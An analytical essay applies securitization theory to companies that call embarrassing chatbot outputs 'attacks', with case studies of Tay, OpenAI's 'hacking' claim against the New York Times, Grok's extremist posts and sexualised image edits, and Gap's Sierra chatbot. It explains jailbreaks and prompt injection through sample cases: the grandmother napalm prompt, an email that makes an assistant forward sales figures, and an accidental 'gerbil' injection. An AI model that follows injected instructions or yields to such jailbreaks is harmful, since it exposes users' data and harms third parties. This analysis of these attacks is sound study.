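# How reputational risk is framed as security in AI products and AI safety research

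## Securitization theory and the words it is applied to

When a chatbot produces something offensive or absurd, the company that runs it can treat the output as a fault in its product or as an embarrassment that calls for an apology. It can also use attack framing, which means describing the output as the result of a hostile act against the system. A company may assign an attack to different staff than a fault and pay for the response from a different budget. Securitization theory, which comes from international relations, explains how people come to treat a problem as a security threat that justifies special measures. With some adaptation, it can also describe what a company does when it calls an embarrassing answer an attack.

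In February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Within about a week, the chatbot had told a user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." An engineer could log that reply as a bug, and a newspaper could report it as a scandal. There were also some grounds for calling it an attack, because the user, who was asking the chatbot what it thought of him, had earlier coaxed it into revealing its confidential instructions and published them. The reply is already listed among security problems, as the title of an entry in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts by the software developer Simon Willison on a class of security vulnerabilities.

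### How a problem becomes a security threat

Securitization theory began as a dispute over the word "security". During the 1980s, many scholars wanted governments to treat environmental damage, welfare and migration as security problems alongside foreign armies. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), thought they had failed to ask whether such problems are handled better once people call them security problems. He argued that the word is historically tied to defence and the state, so using it brings to mind an enemy who must be kept out. Wæver and the British scholar Barry Buzan were the central figures in what became known as the Copenhagen School. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the school, its members distrusted wider use of the word because responses could escalate and escape the ordinary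 limits of law and politics. For example, when one state arms itself to feel safe, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to attack, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe.

Wæver proposed treating "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. An official who says the word takes a problem out of ordinary debate and claims a special right to use any means needed to stop it. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In the framework, a securitizing actor, meaning a speaker with enough standing to be heard, claims that something that must survive faces a threat to its existence. The theory calls this the referent object, and it is usually a state or a nation. If the audience, meaning those whose acceptance the speaker needs, accepts the claim,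 the speaker can take measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase that E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes from the book.

The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 fits the scheme. The speaker was President George W. Bush, the referent object was the country's safety, and the special measure was war. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the research, opens with Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. No such stockpile was found, but the securitization had still succeeded, because success depends on what the audience accepts. Real threats go through the same steps, and one of Wæver's own examples is a foreign army crossing a border. The fact that somebody has securitized a problem is therefore no evidence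 that the threat is imaginary.

A statement or practice that presents something as a security threat is a securitizing move, whether or not anyone believes it. According to the 1998 book, as quoted by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, the issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Stritzel (2007) likewise reports that Wæver and Buzan reserve the term "securitization" for a successful speech act, one that builds a shared understanding. A press release about an "attack" on a chatbot is therefore a securitizing move, but whether it securitizes the issue depends on the customers, journalists and managers who read it.

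Securitizing moves can fail, and Wæver's chief example is the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. For decades the ruling parties there could justify suppressing almost any contact with the West by calling it a security threat. Western politicians who favoured détente, the policy of easing Cold War tension, tried to give them fewer excuses. They wanted matters such as human rights to return to ordinary negotiation, a shift Wæver calls desecuritization. In 1989 the elites lost confidence in their own account of the world, nobody would step forward to call the country to order, and invoking security stopped working. Wæver also concluded that a speaker who invokes security raises the stakes and can lose more than the original dispute was worth. A company that announces an attack takes a similar risk on a small scale, because it gains an excuse but also admits that outsiders can make its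 product do things the company never intended.

### Audiences, routines and experts

The audience is the weakest part of the scheme. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite several scholars who complain that the 1998 book gives no usable test of whether an audience has accepted a security claim, and they report that Wæver himself thinks the concept needs a better definition. One researcher they discuss, who worked on drug and people trafficking in Central Asia, suggested looking for a change of policy. That helps, although the change can be small or large. Most cases also involve several audiences. Mark Salter separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in which different kinds of argument are convincing. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal permission, and his example is again Iraq. Tony Blair never won over the British public, but Parliament's vote for the war was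 all the approval he needed.

Thierry Balzacq's definition of securitization covers metaphors, images, emotions and policy tools as well as speeches, along with the context in which a speaker uses them. For example, a board that has just paid a ransom will readily accept a warning about hackers. Balzacq also replaces the 1998 book's emergency action outside the normal rules with a looser requirement, a "customised policy" against the threat, which can be quite ordinary.

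The Paris School, whose best-known member is the political sociologist Didier Bigo, goes further in the same direction. Stuart Croft places the "insecuritization" theory of Bigo and Jef Huysmans beside the Copenhagen School among the prominent European approaches. Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, and found security in their daily work with databases, risk profiles and visa checks. He thought politicians' speeches often came later. On this view, the wording on an incident form or a software default may matter more than anything a chief executive says.

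Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the theory to computing in a 2009 article, *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*. They described three habits in how people argue about cybersecurity. Speakers describe cascading disasters, in which a failed network brings down banks and power stations. They connect those disasters to everyday experience, so that a careless click at home becomes part of national defence. And they leave the subject to technical experts, whose knowledge the public cannot check and who seem to be outside politics. Hansen and Nissenbaum called this last habit technification. Companies do something similar with chatbots. What a chatbot should say about an election or a religion is an editorial question on which people disagree. When a company classifies the wrong answers as "attacks" and measures a detection rate, it gives that question to engineers,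 although whoever wrote the list of wrong answers has already decided it.

### Reputation as something to manage

None of these writers explains why a company would use the tools of security to protect its standing, but Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, comes closer. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) and *Organized Uncertainty* (2007), he described how reputational risk, the chance that an organisation loses public trust or standing, went from being a side effect of other failures to something organisations manage in its own right.

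Power distinguishes between primary and secondary risk. A hospital's primary risk is that it harms a patient. Its secondary risk is that people blame the hospital, or a particular doctor in it, for the harm. Power argued that as regulators and the public demanded more accountability, professionals spent more of their effort on secondary risk. They wrote disclaimers, kept records that would look good in an inquiry, and grew reluctant to exercise judgement that somebody might later criticise. Unlike fire risk, which exists only where things can burn, reputational risk can arise from almost anything an organisation does, if enough outsiders dislike it. Managers therefore have to guess at opinions and build the guesses into their controls.

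If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the primary risk is harm to the person who takes it, and the secondary risk is bad publicity for the company. One filter may reduce both. But a company that works mainly on publicity will tend to look first for outputs that stand out in a screenshot, which a subtly wrong dose does not. Power wrote about audits and compliance departments, long before chatbots, and did not write about enemies. Still, his work suggests a candidate for what the Copenhagen School calls the referent object, the thing under threat. When a company says that somebody has attacked its chatbot, that object may be the company's own reputation.

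### From states to companies

Wæver gave good reasons for not applying the theory to such cases. He wrote that security refers to the state, and that a security problem determines whether a state survives as a sovereign unit. He criticised colleagues for stretching the concept to cover every human need, which he argued made it so broad as to be meaningless. A rude chatbot does not determine whether Microsoft survives. Software companies have also used "security" as a department name for decades, so an engineer who files a ticket under that heading is not declaring an emergency.

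Parts of securitization theory do not apply to companies. A company has no sovereignty to lose and cannot suspend the law, and claims about survival are rare. Most of its special measures, such as blocking a reply, closing an account or buying a product, are within its existing powers.

The sequence of steps still applies. Someone with standing presents a problem as an enemy's work, an audience accepts or rejects the claim, and acceptance changes what people do next. A software company ordinarily puts a fault in a queue, where a manager weighs it against other faults and the cost of a repair, and treats the user who encountered it as a customer to placate. If the company classes the same output as an attack, it can treat the user as a suspect and justify keeping the details secret, since publishing them would help the next attacker. It can also pay for a filter out of the security budget,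 where the filter competes with defences against other threats instead of with product improvements.

Roe's two kinds of support have rough equivalents here. A journalist who repeats a company's claim that it was attacked gives the company moral support, as some did when Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for its chatbot Tay's racist posts in 2016. A finance director who approves a security purchase gives support closer to Parliament's vote. Purchases also leave records, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can tell when an audience has accepted a claim.

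This extension of securitization theory needs a limit, or Wæver's complaint about a word that covers everything will apply to it too. Companies filter spam and swear words without mentioning enemies, so the existence of a filter is weak evidence of securitization. The theory is useful only where the security label changes how a company handles an output, and where the company could reasonably have chosen another label.

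### What studies of AI securitization have examined

Published research on the securitization of AI concerns states and the experts who advise them. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) collected twenty-five speech acts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They marked up the texts with thirty codes and counted how often each occurred and which occurred together. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

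More usefully, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threat from the language of risk, and both from ordinary politics. A speaker using the language of threat describes a direct danger to something valued, usually with an identifiable enemy, and asks for exceptional measures. A speaker using the language of risk describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, people weigh the problem against other goods, and two of the twenty-five texts did only that. The language varied with the institution. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times, and militarization accounted for 10.67 per cent of its codes, against 1.60 per cent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation accounted for 3.34 per cent of the codes in the report and 20.32 per cent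 in the order.

Counts like these measure vocabulary. They cannot show whether Congress or the public accepted the claims, and on the Copenhagen account securitization consists of that acceptance. The paper's conclusions about the effects on policy rest mostly on earlier literature. Still, its warning that threat language can pull resources towards particular strategic interests at the expense of other priorities applies to companies with little change. Its way of sorting language also applies to them. After the Bing reply, Microsoft could have talked of threat and blamed hostile users, talked of risk and shortened conversations if long ones went wrong more often, or weighed an occasional unpleasant reply against a livelier product and left things as they were.

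*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. It concludes that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different objects. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system whose performance it can improve, and China as part of the social infrastructure. Companies appear in these texts as parties to regulate.

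Of the three studies, *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) comes closest to the corporate case. This conceptual paper divides advanced AI into state-grade systems, which governments treat as a matter of survival, and public-facing commercial systems, which belong to what international relations scholars call low politics. Max notes that the governance of commercial systems is conservative about reputational and liability risks, but applies securitization only to governments' attempts to move commercial technology into the first group, as when US officials describe European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. None of the three studies examines a company that calls its own chatbot's bad answer an attack, so what the theory implies about such a company has to be inferred from other kinds of cases.

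### Safety and security

Much of the confusion about attacks on chatbots starts with people using "safety" and "security" interchangeably. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether or not an adversary is involved. Some writers limit it to catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. AI security means protecting AI systems, and the people who could be harmed through them, from adversaries.

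Official usage is looser. Guo and Zhang measured which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict. The strongest association was with "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones, and "stability" for the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. English-speaking governments have a separate word for each but still switch between them, as Britain did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

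Wæver's work offers a reason to keep them separate. In discussing whether environmental damage is a security problem, he pointed out that such damage is generally unintentional. He added that this makes it no less serious, but that security has traditionally concerned a contest between wills, in which one side tries to force something on another. An oil spill involves no such contest, and neither does a language model's tendency to invent court cases.

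The difference between accidents and attacks also matters to engineers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in ten thousand. If people stumble on those prompts by accident, a filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous answers prevents about 95 per cent of the harm. An adversary, however, searches for the prompts that still work and can reuse them as often as he likes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, makes this point about products that advertise a 95 per cent catch rate, which he calls a failing grade in web application security. Confusing the two problems may therefore lead a company to buy the wrong remedy for accidents, or to believe it has nearly solved the problem of attacks when it has made little progress.

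### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

AI companies commonly call both jailbreaks and prompt injections attacks, but the two differ in this way. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. In a well-known example, the user says their grandmother used to read out napalm recipes and asks for a story in her manner. Prompt injection works on an application built around a model. The application combines the developer's instructions with text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, into one string, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow. If the email contains an instruction to search the inbox for sales figures and forward them to a stranger, the model may follow it.

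Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people had begun to use his term for jailbreaking too. He argued that an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

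He insisted on this mainly because the stakes differ. Willison wrote that the most common risk from jailbreaking is the "screenshot attack", in which somebody tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and posts a screenshot, and the company gets bad press. Failures like this, which mainly harm the reputation of the company that made or deployed the system, can be called embarrassing failures. Prompt injection can also be harmless, as when a translation program starts talking like a pirate. It becomes serious when an application such as an email assistant can read private data and act on it, because the victim is then the person whose email it reads.

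The defences also differ. A detector trained to recognise the grandmother story may miss the instruction about sales figures, because a request to search and forward email looks normal out of context. Confusing the two problems also leads people to dismiss the dangerous one because they are not worried about the embarrassing one. Willison observed in 2025 that developers who think prompt injection is another name for jailbreaking often ignore it, because they do not see why they should care if a model embarrasses its vendor. Others dismiss it because they dislike censorship and assume that any protection must be a safety filter.

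Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. According to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a post by the AI security vendor Pillar Security, jailbreaking is classed as a form of prompt injection in both the 2025 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. This makes some sense, because both involve input crafted to change what a model does. Willison himself conceded that the two overlap a good deal. Chat products often impose their rules through a hidden instruction joined to the user's text, so a user can sometimes jailbreak a product by prompt injection. Jailbreaking techniques can also defeat defences against injection.

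His definitions have held up better than his estimate of the stakes. In March 2024 he knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbroken model, and he thought that determined criminals had other sources of information. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had jailbroken its coding tool, Claude Code, and used it to break into several organisations. Jailbreaks can do more harm as models become more capable. Many still risk little more than embarrassing a company, but readers can no longer tell from the word "jailbreak" alone whether more is at stake.

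### Three questions to ask of an "attack"

Calling a bad output an attack makes several claims at once, and some can be true while others are false. The first is that someone hostile deliberately caused the output. This is clearly true of a thief who plants instructions in an email. A person trying to get a funny screenshot also acts deliberately, but may be bored or curious, or may be a reporter checking whether the product works as advertised. Hostility towards a company's image also differs from hostility towards its users, and a company has an interest in treating them as the same.

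AI failures differ in who bears the loss. If an assistant forwards sales figures to a stranger, its user does. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, the loss falls on people who may never have used the model. If a chatbot swears in a screenshot, the company bears most of the loss, though a slur can also injure the person it is aimed at. Nearly every failure damages the company's reputation at least a little, so the useful test is what harm would remain if nobody ever heard about the event. In the first example, a stranger would still have the user's sales figures.

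Prompt injection can also occur in ordinary use. In June 2024 Willison described a developer who had loaded the documentation for one of Willison's own programs into a demonstration chatbot and asked it for the meaning of life. The chatbot replied as a witty gerbil because its search of the documentation had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be one. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection attack, although there was no attacker. The mechanism was the same as in the email theft. Keeping instructions separate from content would have prevented both, whereas a filter trained to spot malicious wording would have missed the gerbil prompt.

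## How companies describe embarrassing outputs as attacks

Between 2016 and 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the chatbot supplier Sierra all had to explain outputs that embarrassed them or caused more serious harm, and each at some point blamed an attack, a hack or tampering. How accurate that was depends on whether someone hostile caused the output on purpose, whether ordinary use would have led to the same result, and who would have been harmed if nobody had heard about it.

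### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was meant to entertain people aged 18 to 24 and to help Microsoft study conversation. Within hours it was repeating racist remarks that users had sent it and producing more of its own. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets when Microsoft suspended it.

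Within a day, Microsoft went from accusing Tay's users of misusing a feature to accusing them of attacking a system. On the Thursday, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in an email quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On the Friday, Microsoft published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), in which Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

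Lee was partly right. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan had urged one another to feed Tay racist material, so the effort was coordinated and malicious. The word "vulnerability" is harder to justify. In software it normally means a specific flaw that lets an outsider do something the designers meant to prevent. The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft did not explain what Tay's flaw was, and the users had mostly done what the product invited them to do. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). A chatbot that learns from the public will also learn from its unpleasant members, and an engineer could have called this a design problem as easily as a security problem.

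It is less clear whether Tay would have gone wrong without a campaign. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence, because about 40 million people in China were using its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, though on a heavily censored internet. On Twitter in 2016, a bot that learned from strangers would probably have picked up slurs eventually. Most of the damage was to Microsoft's reputation, but the tweets were public and the people they insulted could read them. Lee acknowledged the harm to those people when he apologised for tweets that were "hurtful" as well as offensive.

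Lee also wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." Most companies say less than that, but he accepted responsibility only for failing to foresee an attack, not for building a chatbot that republished strangers' words under Microsoft's name. Madhumita Murgia of *The Telegraph* expected the company to turn the affair into a debate about how hateful Twitter users were. Security catalogues later listed the Tay incident as an attack, as Lee had described it.

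### OpenAI and the New York Times, February 2024

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Exhibit J of its complaint contained more than a hundred pages of examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4 model had reproduced Times articles almost word for word. Two months later OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the suit, alleging that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the motion's opening at length. OpenAI said that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and broken the terms of use with deceptive prompts. Another part of the motion, quoted by Silicon Republic, said that even then the Times had to feed in portions of the articles it wanted back.

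OpenAI's motion also gave a much more ordinary explanation for the near-verbatim text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that the company attributed it to unintended regurgitation and hallucination, and said it was working on both. Regurgitation happens when a model memorises passages from its training data, especially ones that appear there many times, and continues them when given the beginning. A user can prompt the model to produce such a passage only because the model memorised it when OpenAI trained it.

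The New York Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that OpenAI "bizarrely mischaracterizes as 'hacking'" the use of its own products to look for evidence of copying. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) quotes this reply and adds that OpenAI neither named the supposed hacker nor accused the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. In a filing that March, the Times said that it had prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its own articles. Both sides therefore agreed that the Times had supplied pieces of its articles, but they disagreed about how much effort the results had taken and whether ordinary users would ever see similar output.

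The Times acted deliberately and was hostile to OpenAI, as any plaintiff is to a defendant, but it was not hostile to OpenAI's users, and nobody lost data. If the copying was unlawful, the newspaper suffered the loss, and would have done so even if nobody had published the examples. But if only the Times could obtain the passages, and only by supplying half of an article it already owned, few readers would have used ChatGPT as a substitute for a subscription. OpenAI therefore had a real argument about how typical the examples were, which it could have made without using the word "hack".

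In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion, dismissing some claims about the removal of copyright information but allowing the contributory infringement claim to proceed. That claim would hold OpenAI responsible for copying by its users. In allowing it, Stein relied on Exhibit J and on allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Stein did not decide whether anybody had hacked anything. Since the hacking allegation was unlikely to help OpenAI's motion under that rule, the company may have written the passage partly for readers outside the courtroom.

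The allegation then became a problem for OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* reports that the publishers asked for a large sample of ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the claim that they had "hacked" their evidence. OpenAI objected on privacy and relevance grounds. In a memorandum to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang nevertheless found the logs relevant both to the alleged infringement and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. Stein upheld her ruling.

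In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had said that ordinary users would not see regurgitated outputs, and the court wanted to look at what ordinary users had seen. The case fits well with Wæver's observation that a speaker who invokes security raises the stakes.

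### Grok's prompts and posts, 2025

Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with a public account on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 the account began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

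xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. The change had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said that somebody had circumvented its review process, and it promised checks to stop employees altering the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also began publishing Grok's prompts, which let outsiders inspect them.

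In computer crime, "unauthorized" usually describes an intruder, but xAI's remedy implies that the culprit was an employee. Employees can also be security threats, and the word was accurate if one of them deliberately bypassed a review. xAI did not name the person. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* asked who it was, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which gave reporters another reason to ask.

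xAI had also used the explanation before. In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed a recent recruit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes the repetition. After two such incidents in three months, outsiders still could not tell a rogue employee from a badly supervised one. The users, at least, had done nothing unusual. They asked about baseball and got propaganda, and would have been misinformed whether or not the press noticed.

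On 8 July 2025 Grok's account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk pointed to users the next day, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated". On 12 July xAI apologised and instead blamed an update to the code surrounding the model. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The update had added instructions to match the tone of a post and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct.

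The two accounts are compatible, since some users did goad Grok and the new instructions made goading work, but they imply different fixes. xAI should look for manipulators if users were the cause, but if its own instructions told Grok to imitate whoever was talking to it, the fix is to delete them, as xAI did. The second account was more specific and more useful than anything Microsoft had published about Tay, though the failure it described was very similar. Lee could say in 2016 that Microsoft had not foreseen the possibility, whereas xAI could have learned from Tay nine years later.

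### Grok's images of real people, January 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. A new feature let users do this by replying to someone else's post, and Grok's account published the result in the same thread. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

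Those totals come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article that also describes a separate count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, carries the name of another non-profit, AI Forensics. All three analyses used AI models to classify the images.

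| Count | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January, with 100 checked by hand | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| *New York Times*, in Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January, with a selection checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
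| CCDH, in Conger and colleagues | A random 20,000 from about 11 days starting on 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

A fourth, still higher figure comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who calculated that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. Much of the variation comes from definitions. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, whereas the *Times* counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. None of the methods could establish whether the person in a picture had agreed to it, so the counts would include users who put themselves in bikinis as a joke.

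CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of about 23,000. Chance alone could move that total by four or five thousand in either direction, and it is not a count of illegal images because the definition includes swimwear. Still, even the lowest of the overall estimates implies more abuse than a few clever attackers could account for.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January a post from the Grok account had admitted "lapses in safeguards". X said it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. *California AG to probe Musk's Grok for nonconsensual deepfakes* (Smalley) reports that Musk had responded publicly only with laughing emojis until 14 January, when he said that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, "Literally zero", and that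 it would refuse to produce anything illegal. In the same statement, he acknowledged that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected, and wrote that if this happens, "we fix the bug immediately".

His "literally zero" covered only naked images of minors, a narrower category than any of the counts. The remark about hacking is easier to check. Bouchaud found that the most common words in the image requests included "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing". Users asked for what they wanted in plain language and received it, including sexual edits of photographs that teenagers appeared to have posted of themselves. Plain requests also worked for terrorist imagery, including one to replace a Nazi flag with an Islamic State flag. Bouchaud concluded that xAI was not filtering its inputs sufficiently. Some people may have bypassed whatever filters existed, but most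 did not need to.

Many of these users were hostile to the women in the photographs, not to Grok, which did what they asked. The episode was therefore misuse of a product, and X had a fair point when it said that the people who typed the requests were responsible for them. An attack on Grok would have meant that somebody had defeated its safeguards. By calling the episode an attack, Musk shifted attention from why xAI had released a tool that undressed strangers on request to whether anyone had tampered with it.

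The harm would also have occurred if newspapers had not reported it and xAI had avoided a scandal. Jess Asato, a British MP, had publicly criticised Musk and Grok before users had Grok make sexualised images of her. She says one video showed her being drugged in preparation for a sexual assault. In July 2026 she asked the High Court in London to make xAI install permanent safeguards. Her lawyers argue that the content was possible because of how xAI had built and trained Grok (Stanciuc, 2026).

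Other evidence also points to decisions at xAI and X as the cause. xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August. The legal commentator Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. EU law also requires X to assess the risks of its service each year, and none of its three reports so far had mentioned Grok. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" and then rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that xAI deliberately removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. This is an opinion about motive, which the courts have yet to test.

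### Gap's shopping assistant, December 2025

Sierra, a start-up valued at $10 billion, supplies companies with customer service chatbots. In December 2025, its chatbot for the clothing retailer Gap answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that Sierra apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor".

According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Rachel Whetstone, Sierra's head of communications, said that this person had spent about a week trying "to maliciously jailbreak over a dozen" of its clients' chatbots. Sierra's abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where it failed because the guardrails, software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks some of it, had been "inadvertently misconfigured". The headline's "brand safety" is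 an advertising term for keeping a company's name away from content that would embarrass it, and it fairly describes what was at stake.

If Whetstone's account is correct, the attack was real, because a confused shopper would not try the same thing on a dozen companies in a week. But the attack alone explains little, since by her account the other clients faced the same person and had no trouble. Gap differed in its configuration. Sierra deserves credit for saying so, though its statement about the attempts it had stopped was also good advertising to its remaining clients. Sierra is the only source for those attempts.

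Others doubted that the culprit had needed much skill. In *The Gap incident*, Chai wrote that users had "simply asked off-topic questions" and received answers, though Chai markets a rival product and had reason to make Sierra look careless. EMARKETER, however, wrote that users had tricked the chatbot. With the guardrails misconfigured, an ordinary customer could plausibly have gotten similar answers by accident, and nobody would have called that customer a bad actor.

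There is no sign that anyone lost money or data, or that Gap's chatbot sent offensive material to people who had not asked for it. Without the press coverage, there would have been almost no harm. Of all these episodes, Gap's comes closest to being only an embarrassment. Calling it an attack was still reasonably accurate, because a real attack can threaten very little besides a company's image.

### Culprits, victims and patches

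When a company says it was attacked, it blames someone. Microsoft blamed a "subset of people", OpenAI an unnamed hacker, xAI an unidentified employee and Sierra a bad actor, but none of them publicly identified the individuals. The companies may have had sound reasons, such as protecting privacy or not wanting to reward attention-seekers, but the public could not check the claim on which the rest of each company's account depended.

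Describing an embarrassing output as an attack also makes the company a victim. This was useful to OpenAI, which was being sued and could present itself as the injured party. Sierra was both a supplier whose product had failed Gap and the target of an unknown jailbreaker, so it apologised to Gap and accused the jailbreaker. Microsoft combined an apology and an accusation in a single blog post. Musk's account, by contrast, leaves out the women in the photographs and treats Grok as the only injured party, with a bug as the injury.

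All four companies promised a patch, as they would for a bug. A patch implies that the product is sound apart from one flaw. That was probably true for Gap. It was less true of Tay, which Microsoft never permanently restored and replaced with Zo, a different chatbot that declined to discuss politics or religion. X's changes to Grok were decisions about what to sell and to whom more than patches, and X could have made them before launch. On 8 January it restricted image creation to people who paid for certain features, and a week later it announced that the public account would no longer put real people in revealing clothes.

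They were also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that the account would still put women in leotards, and that the separate Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the service was still hosting such deepfakes in June 2026.

A company in Sierra's position does not have to call the incident an attack. In January 2024, the parcel firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. Beauchamp had egged it on, and one post about it drew 800,000 views in a day. Much like Sierra, DPD faced public ridicule and a user who was trying to make its product misbehave. But it blamed an update and switched the chatbot off, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots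 Dumb?* DPD may have described the incident this way simply because no security department was involved.

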